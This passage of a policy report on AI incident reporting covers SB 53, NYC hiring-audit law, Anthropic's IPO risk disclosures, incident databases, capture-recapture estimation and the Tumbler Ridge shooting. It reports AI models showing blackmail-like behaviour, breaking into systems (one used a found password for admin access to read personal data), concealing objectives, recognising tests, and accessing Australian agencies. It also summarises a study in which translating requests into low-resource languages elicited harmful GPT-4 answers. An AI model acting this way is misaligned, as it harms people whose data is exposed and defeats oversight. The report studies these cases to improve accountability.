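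But legal enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to stop a release if a model finds more than five serious flaws in a standard set of programs, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". Only the first can clearly break its promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, says SB 53 at minimum requires little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicating honestly about it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see whether its promises get vaguer.

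### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144, an older law, shows what can happen when the companies a law regulates decide whether it applies to them. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about a tool at least ten business days before using it.

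The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most often selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. It would be easy to conclude that some 95% of the employers were breaking the law, but the figures can't show that. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, so several kinds of employer look the same to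 them:

| What the employer does | Published audit? | Breaks the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses no automated tool | No | No |
| Uses a tool, but gives its score less weight than interviews | No | No |
| Relies mainly on the tool's score and ignores the law | No | Yes |
| Relies mainly on the tool's score and follows the law | Yes | No |

Finding no audit does not show that an employer has failed to comply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." The published audits are also hard to interpret. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, which may mean the tools were fair. But an employer with a bad result could also avoid publishing it by dropping the tool, or by deciding that a human was really making the decision and that the law did not apply.

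The New York State Comptroller's audit of the law's enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that non-compliance partly explains the low numbers. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints but had received only two in about two years, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

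The auditors' 17 cases are only potential violations, partly because of the same discretion over what the law covers. But the gap between one and 17 is a warning for California, where the first public allegation under SB 53 also came from outside the government.

SB 53 leaves less room for this kind of discretion, because its main threshold is a number of computing operations. But outsiders often can't check the number, and developers make other judgements about what to cover. Under Anthropic's own policy, a risk report covers an internal model when the company determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The August report describes one such model, Model 2. If a report mentioned no internal model, readers could not tell whether the company had none or had judged that none was risky enough to include.

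Requiring public statements would be a simple change that would help in both cases. An employer that uses no covered tool would have to say so, and a developer would have to state that it has no unreported model above a given threshold. Some would lie, but a false statement is easier to punish than a failure to make one.

### Do company risk disclosures inform investors?

Financial regulation provides a much longer record of written risk disclosure. Since 2005, American public companies have generally had to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Critics expected companies to list every imaginable risk in language that revealed nothing.

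Campbell and colleagues (2014) found in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* that companies facing more risk wrote more about it in their mandatory disclosures, and that the kind of risk they faced affected which subjects they wrote about most. Investors also seemed to use the information. Longer risk sections were associated with higher market measures of risk, lower company value, and a smaller gap in knowledge between better- and worse-informed investors.

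*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) gives more support to the critics. The typical annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. The text became more repetitive, less specific and harder to read, with more boilerplate (standard phrases that many companies share). A statistical method sorted the text into 150 topics, and three of them, including risk factors, explained almost all of the growth.

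Both findings can be true, because a lender that writes ten pages about bad loans may well be riskier than one that writes two, even if every sentence is standard. Campbell and colleagues could detect this link between length and risk because they had thousands of comparable reports and an independent measure of risk in share prices. Researchers have neither for frontier AI, so a long section on biological weapons could mean that a model is dangerous or that the company is careful.

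Changes in a report's text may be more useful than its length. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen found that companies that changed the wording of their reports later had lower share returns than those that repeated the previous year's text. Changes to risk sections were especially informative, yet investors seemed not to notice them at first. The two changes in Anthropic's August report suggest that readers of AI risk reports should also start by comparing each version with the last.

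### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public.

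Most of the dangers from AI itself that Anthropic described to investors were not new. It warned that its models had shown behaviour resembling blackmail, which it had already reported in a 2025 system card. It also disclosed the four break-ins by its models, at least three of which were already public by August. In one, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then read somebody's personal information. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" as they get better at concealing their objectives. The August report had included a similar concern about models that recognise when they are being tested.

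In the filing, Anthropic also told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. It also acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the most capable models, and that those models may advance faster than its safety measures. A safety report can describe when a company would hold back a model, but these financial details help outsiders judge how much that would cost.

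Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus to cover them. This is because securities law requires a company to disclose what could hurt its shareholders, so a harm that falls entirely on other people matters only if it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

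### Does liability make companies more candid?

Anthropic has stronger legal reasons to be accurate in the filing than in a system card. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false or misleading filing without proving that the company meant to deceive. Directors, the officers who sign the filing and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they took enough care. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the ban on false statements doesn't cover those made reasonably and in good faith.

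Research suggests that this kind of pressure can improve risk disclosure. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Nelson and Pritchard studied companies before and after the 2005 rule. While disclosure was voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued described more risks, updated the text more and wrote more readably. After disclosure became mandatory, the other companies largely caught up.

Courts have also discouraged companies from presenting past events as mere possibilities. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over its warning that outsiders could misuse its users' data. The investors alleged that Facebook knew this had already happened. In its filing, Anthropic states that the break-ins happened, as this decision would encourage, but the company had already said so publicly.

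Liability can also lead companies to write longer documents without being more candid. A company may be sued for omitting a risk, but is unlikely to be sued for listing too many. Banks that fear fines similarly report too many transactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds much of the filing repetitive boilerplate. He argues that it downplays the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

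Shortly before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10% and said the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledges that concern about catastrophic or existential risk exists "within our organization". That is a weaker statement than Hubinger's, though he was giving a personal opinion and the company was describing its business.

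One filing can't show how much liability affected what the company disclosed, because a company that wants to sell shares also has reasons to sound confident. A better test would compare what several developers write about the same incident in their safety reports and in their filings.

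## What can be inferred about harm in places without reporting duties?

A lack of reports from a country without a reporting duty doesn't show that AI does little harm there. Analysts can try to estimate the harm by applying a rate from elsewhere, counting news stories, or comparing two incomplete lists of incidents. These methods work worst in countries with the least information, where they often underestimate the harm.

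An empty record can mean that there was no harm, that nobody detected the harm, or that nobody had to report it. In the invented example from the first section, 15% of harms in Region A reached the record. If there were 20 harms in Region A and each had an independent 15% chance of reaching the record, the chance of an empty record would be 0.85^20, or about 4%. An empty record there would therefore be good evidence of fewer than 20 harms. Region B's empty record doesn't support the same conclusion, because Region B had no disclosure duty.

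### Borrowing a rate from another country

The simplest estimate takes the rate of harm in a country with good records and multiplies it by the amount of use in the country without them:

harms in B = (harms in A ÷ hours of use in A) × hours of use in B

Suppose a chatbot causes 20 serious harms in 10 million hours of use in country A, and people in country B use it for 3 million hours. The estimate for B is six harms. It is right only if several things are true:

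- Both countries have the same version of the product.
- The product works as well in B's languages as in A's.
- Its safeguards work as well in B.
- People in B use it for similar purposes and are no more vulnerable to its mistakes.
- A's count includes every harm, or analysts know what share is missing.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If companies in A report only 15% of harms, the calculation gives the number of reports B would have if it had the same law and equally attentive companies. The number of harms in B would be more than six times the number of reports.

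Language is a clear case where the other conditions can fail. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into other languages and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to about 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. Somebody who tried several less-used languages in turn could get a harmful answer to 79%. Developers have replaced GPT-4 several times since, so these percentages don't describe current models, but they show that a good safety record in English may not hold in other languages.

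The estimate for country B would rise from six harms to ten if a third of its use were in a language in which the chatbot caused harm three times as often.

Safeguards also depend on local services. A chatbot that tells suicidal users to call a helpline protects them only if a helpline answers in their language.

A worldwide rate can also overstate local harm because users differ between places. Claude users in India, for example, do more programming than users worldwide. If programming is safer than medical advice, the worldwide rate would be higher than the actual harm per hour in India.

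### Pollution when nobody is measuring

Research on air pollution shows another problem with borrowed rates, which is that people may behave differently when they know someone is measuring. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring sites take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule that local officials and companies can look up. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare the air near these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

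The air was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days. This gap disappeared when officials closed a monitoring site, which suggests that the schedule had caused it. The gap was largest when pollution was high and a city was most at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions. According to the American Economic Association, the areas with the largest gaps tended to have wood product manufacturing and mining.

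The error was small on average. If pollution is measured one day in six and is 1.6% lower on that day, the official average is about 1.3% too low. An error of that size matters mainly for a city close to the legal limit.

Some officials may avoid taking readings at all. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether monitors stopped working more often on days when the local government had forecast bad air. At one monitor in Jersey City, the share of days with a reading was a third lower when bad air was forecast. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Most monitors showed no such pattern, but in those 14 areas a missing reading was more likely to hide a bad day than a good one.

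Officials can also choose where to measure. The economists Corbett Grainger, Andrew Schreiber and Wonjun Chang used satellite data to study where American officials put new monitors, and concluded that some avoided pollution hotspots. In China, *Strategic Capture of Monitors* found that air pollution dropped around the time a city signed other contracts with the company that ran its monitors. The researchers suspected that cities were buying better readings.

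These studies were possible because satellites observe the places and days that official monitors miss. Regulators have no comparable way to observe AI, but they can make their inspections less predictable. If officials always examined developers' logs from the first week of a quarter, developers could take more care that week. Officials would get a better estimate of what happens in other weeks if they picked the dates at random afterwards.

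### Why registers from different countries don't add up

Even when two countries both require reports, their records may not be directly comparable. The United States, Canada and Mexico each have a public register of toxic releases, and a commission set up by the three governments combines the data in a report series called *Taking Stock*. Canada's register covers oil and gas extraction and public sewage works, which the American Toxics Release Inventory largely leaves out. Mexico's list of chemicals is much shorter than the American one, and only a minority of chemicals appear on all three lists.

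An invented example shows what can go wrong:

| Tonnes reported | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | 100 | 120 |
| Oil and gas wells | 300 | Not covered |
| Total in the register | 400 | 120 |

Country P appears to pollute more than three times as much as Country Q, but its factories release less. P's wells may be no dirtier than Q's either. Analysts can make the comparison fairer by limiting it to the chemicals and industries that every register covers, but here that would discard three-quarters of P's data.

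For AI, the same method would leave almost nothing to compare. An analyst could compare California with the EU only on events that both require developers to report, such as a death caused by loss of control of a very large model. The EU's reports on discrimination or damage to health would have no Californian equivalent, and the analyst could infer nothing from the comparison about a country with no register.

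### What news-based databases miss

Three public databases try to cover the whole world without relying on legal reporting duties. Volunteers submit news reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in the news, and AIAAIC also draws mainly on public reporting. All three rely mainly on English-language sources, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes in its study of 1,331 incidents involving children.

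In the AIAAIC database, 46.9% of the incidents happened in the United States, 6.5% in the UK and 5.9% in China, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, but its true share of incidents is probably well above that, because Americans use AI more than most and American companies adopted much of it early. Still, the United States accounted for only about 22% of Claude use in 2025. The large gap between 22% and 46.9% suggests that the database overcounts American incidents, though usage data for one product in one period can't show by how much.

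The AIID's contents also depend on a few people's habits. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that appear in the media, almost all from English-language reports. Often a single contributor submits many of the articles about an incident. One contributor described stopping the search when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

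*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) identifies six steps between a harm and its entry in a public database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives and pass the record on. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. Moderate differences between countries at each step multiply. If incidents in one country have an 80% chance of passing each step, 26% reach the database. If the chance in another country is 60%, only 5% do, so the second country would look more than five times as safe even if both had the same number of incidents.

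Some harms are hard to find in any country. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out that dramatic events make news, but a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that a journalist could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to investors and warns that the incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations.

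Trends in the AIID's count are unreliable too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that public interest in AI can raise the count even if incidents are no more common, while journalists may lose interest in failures that have become routine. The paper suggests that the growing underreporting probably outweighs the extra attention.

The databases are much better at showing what can go wrong than how often it does. One well-documented case of a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose is a good reason for a health ministry to test the same product, even if the databases have no entries from its own country.

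### Estimating the incidents on neither list

Researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Biologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a country's official list has 60 AI incidents, a media list has 50, and 15 are on both. The official list therefore contains 15 of the 50 media incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, its 60 entries imply a total of 200:

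N = (official list × media list) ÷ incidents on both = (60 × 50) ÷ 15 = 200

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different incidents, so an estimated 105 are on neither. Because the overlap is only 15, chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and a standard 95% range for the total is roughly 130 to 260.

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. Publicity breaks this assumption, because a famous incident attracts journalists and also makes it hard for a company not to report. In this invented country, the true total is 400:

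| | Well-publicised incidents | Obscure incidents | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| On the official list | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| On the media list | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| On both | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Estimate from the formula | 40 | 360 | 200 |

The lists have the same totals as before, so the formula again gives 200, half the true number. Well-publicised incidents account for most of the overlap and make the official list look more complete than it is.

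If analysts could separate the two groups, they would get the right total by estimating each and adding the results. But the estimate for obscure incidents would depend on an overlap of only three. If the media list had happened to include a different obscure incident in place of one of those three, reducing the overlap to two, the estimate would rise from 360 to 540.

Errors in matching the lists also distort the estimate. If analysts recognised only 10 of the 15 shared incidents, they would estimate 300 in total. Outsiders can't match California's incidents because the public summary will be anonymised. State officials could, since they will hold the full reports, and they could publish the estimate without identifying any company.

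A country missing from both lists gets no estimate, because the formula becomes zero times zero divided by zero. News coverage alone doesn't make an estimate possible, because without an official list there is still no overlap between the two. Applying another country's ratio of total to recorded incidents also fails when a country has no recorded incidents, because the result is always zero.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

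A company can have important information about a danger in a country that doesn't require it to tell anyone. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Five victims were students and one was an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

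OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then considered referring it to the police. They decided that it did not show "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold at the time. Giansante recounts in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that some employees had urged OpenAI to alert the police. The company found a second account only after her name became public.

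Giansante, writing in May for a Canadian internet policy clinic, found no clear legal framework requiring AI companies to report such concerns. Canadian banks, by contrast, must report transactions they suspect involve money laundering or terrorist financing.

It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, or whether ChatGPT contributed to it. Victims' families are suing OpenAI, but a lawsuit does not establish either. The case does show that the missing step came after detection. OpenAI's system found the account and its staff discussed it, but the company applied its own rule and decided against a referral.

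California's law would not have required a report, even though OpenAI is based there. The law was not yet in force in June 2025, and a user's violent messages do not fit any of its four kinds of critical safety incident.

### What Canada has changed so far

OpenAI made the first changes voluntarily. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account to the police. It also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Global News (2026) reported that in March OpenAI's chief executive agreed to give the government a report on the company's new systems.

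Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. It would apply to chatbots with more users than a threshold the government has yet to set, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, which expects to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Canada therefore has no new law in force in response to the shooting.

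The bill's sections on chatbots contain no explicit duty to tell the police about a dangerous user. Under the text in House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. Later regulations could require further measures. Operators would also have to submit a digital safety plan that includes:

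- their criteria, "if any", for deciding whether to notify the police that somebody may kill or seriously injure another person
- how many times they notified the police
- which police forces they notified, and in what circumstances

If these rules had applied in June 2025, the count of notifications would not have included Van Rootselaar's account, because OpenAI did not notify anyone. A company with a very high threshold for notification could report zero and appear to have no dangerous users. The plan would be more useful if it also gave the number of accounts that reviewers considered referring but did not refer.

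OpenAI's voluntary figures have the same weakness. The company made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It plans to report regularly from early 2027.

Canadian authorities have also struggled to get information after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its interactions with the shooter, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September. OpenAI is challenging the order in court. The province has sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general says the company refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). If a wealthy province investigating a public tragedy has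 this much difficulty, a poorer country would probably find it at least as hard.

### Sending reports across borders

Recording the product, date, country and type of harm in a common format would help officials match duplicates and compare similar incidents. In February 2025 the OECD published a reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria, of which only seven are mandatory for anyone who uses it. But the framework is voluntary, and a common format does not produce reports from countries where nobody has to file them.

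Regulators could also share the reports they already receive. Medical device regulators exchange confidential warnings about serious problems through an international forum, and the American clearing house for child abuse material passes companies' reports to police abroad. SB 53 lists the authorities California may share incident reports with, but the list does not include foreign governments.

Officials may also withhold reports because they worry about leaking trade secrets or security flaws. They could first send other governments a short notice with the product's name, the type of failure and the date, then send the full report only to those that agree to protect it.

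The speed of disclosure also matters. OpenAI's models accessed four Australian agencies in June 2026, and the company named them in late September, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). A duty to notify the affected country would at least set a deadline, though the deadline would run only from the day the company discovered the incident.

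The most ambitious remedy is a duty to report harm wherever it occurs. Read literally, New York's law may already impose one. American drug law is a precedent, since it requires companies to report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, even if the patient was abroad. A report of a side effect in Brazil can help American doctors who prescribe the same drug. Similarly, an AI model's failure in one country can recur in others where people use the same model.

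One objection to requiring reports of harm abroad is sovereignty. A foreign regulator would collect information about a country's citizens, perhaps against its privacy laws, and would decide which of their injuries had to be reported. If New York's regulator received a report of a death in Nairobi and Kenya's government did not, Kenyans might reasonably object that New York had learned from the death without telling them. Requiring the developer to send Kenya a copy, without the victim's personal details unless Kenyan law allowed them, would answer much of this objection.

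The other main objection is the burden on developers. A developer can't read every newspaper and court record, and a duty to investigate every complaint in every language could overwhelm a small company. But a duty limited to serious incidents that a developer already knows about would add little work. It would also miss the most incidents where the developer has no staff who speak the language and no easy way for people to complain. A stronger rule could require large developers to accept complaints in every language in which they market a product, so their workload would depend on the countries where they choose to do business.
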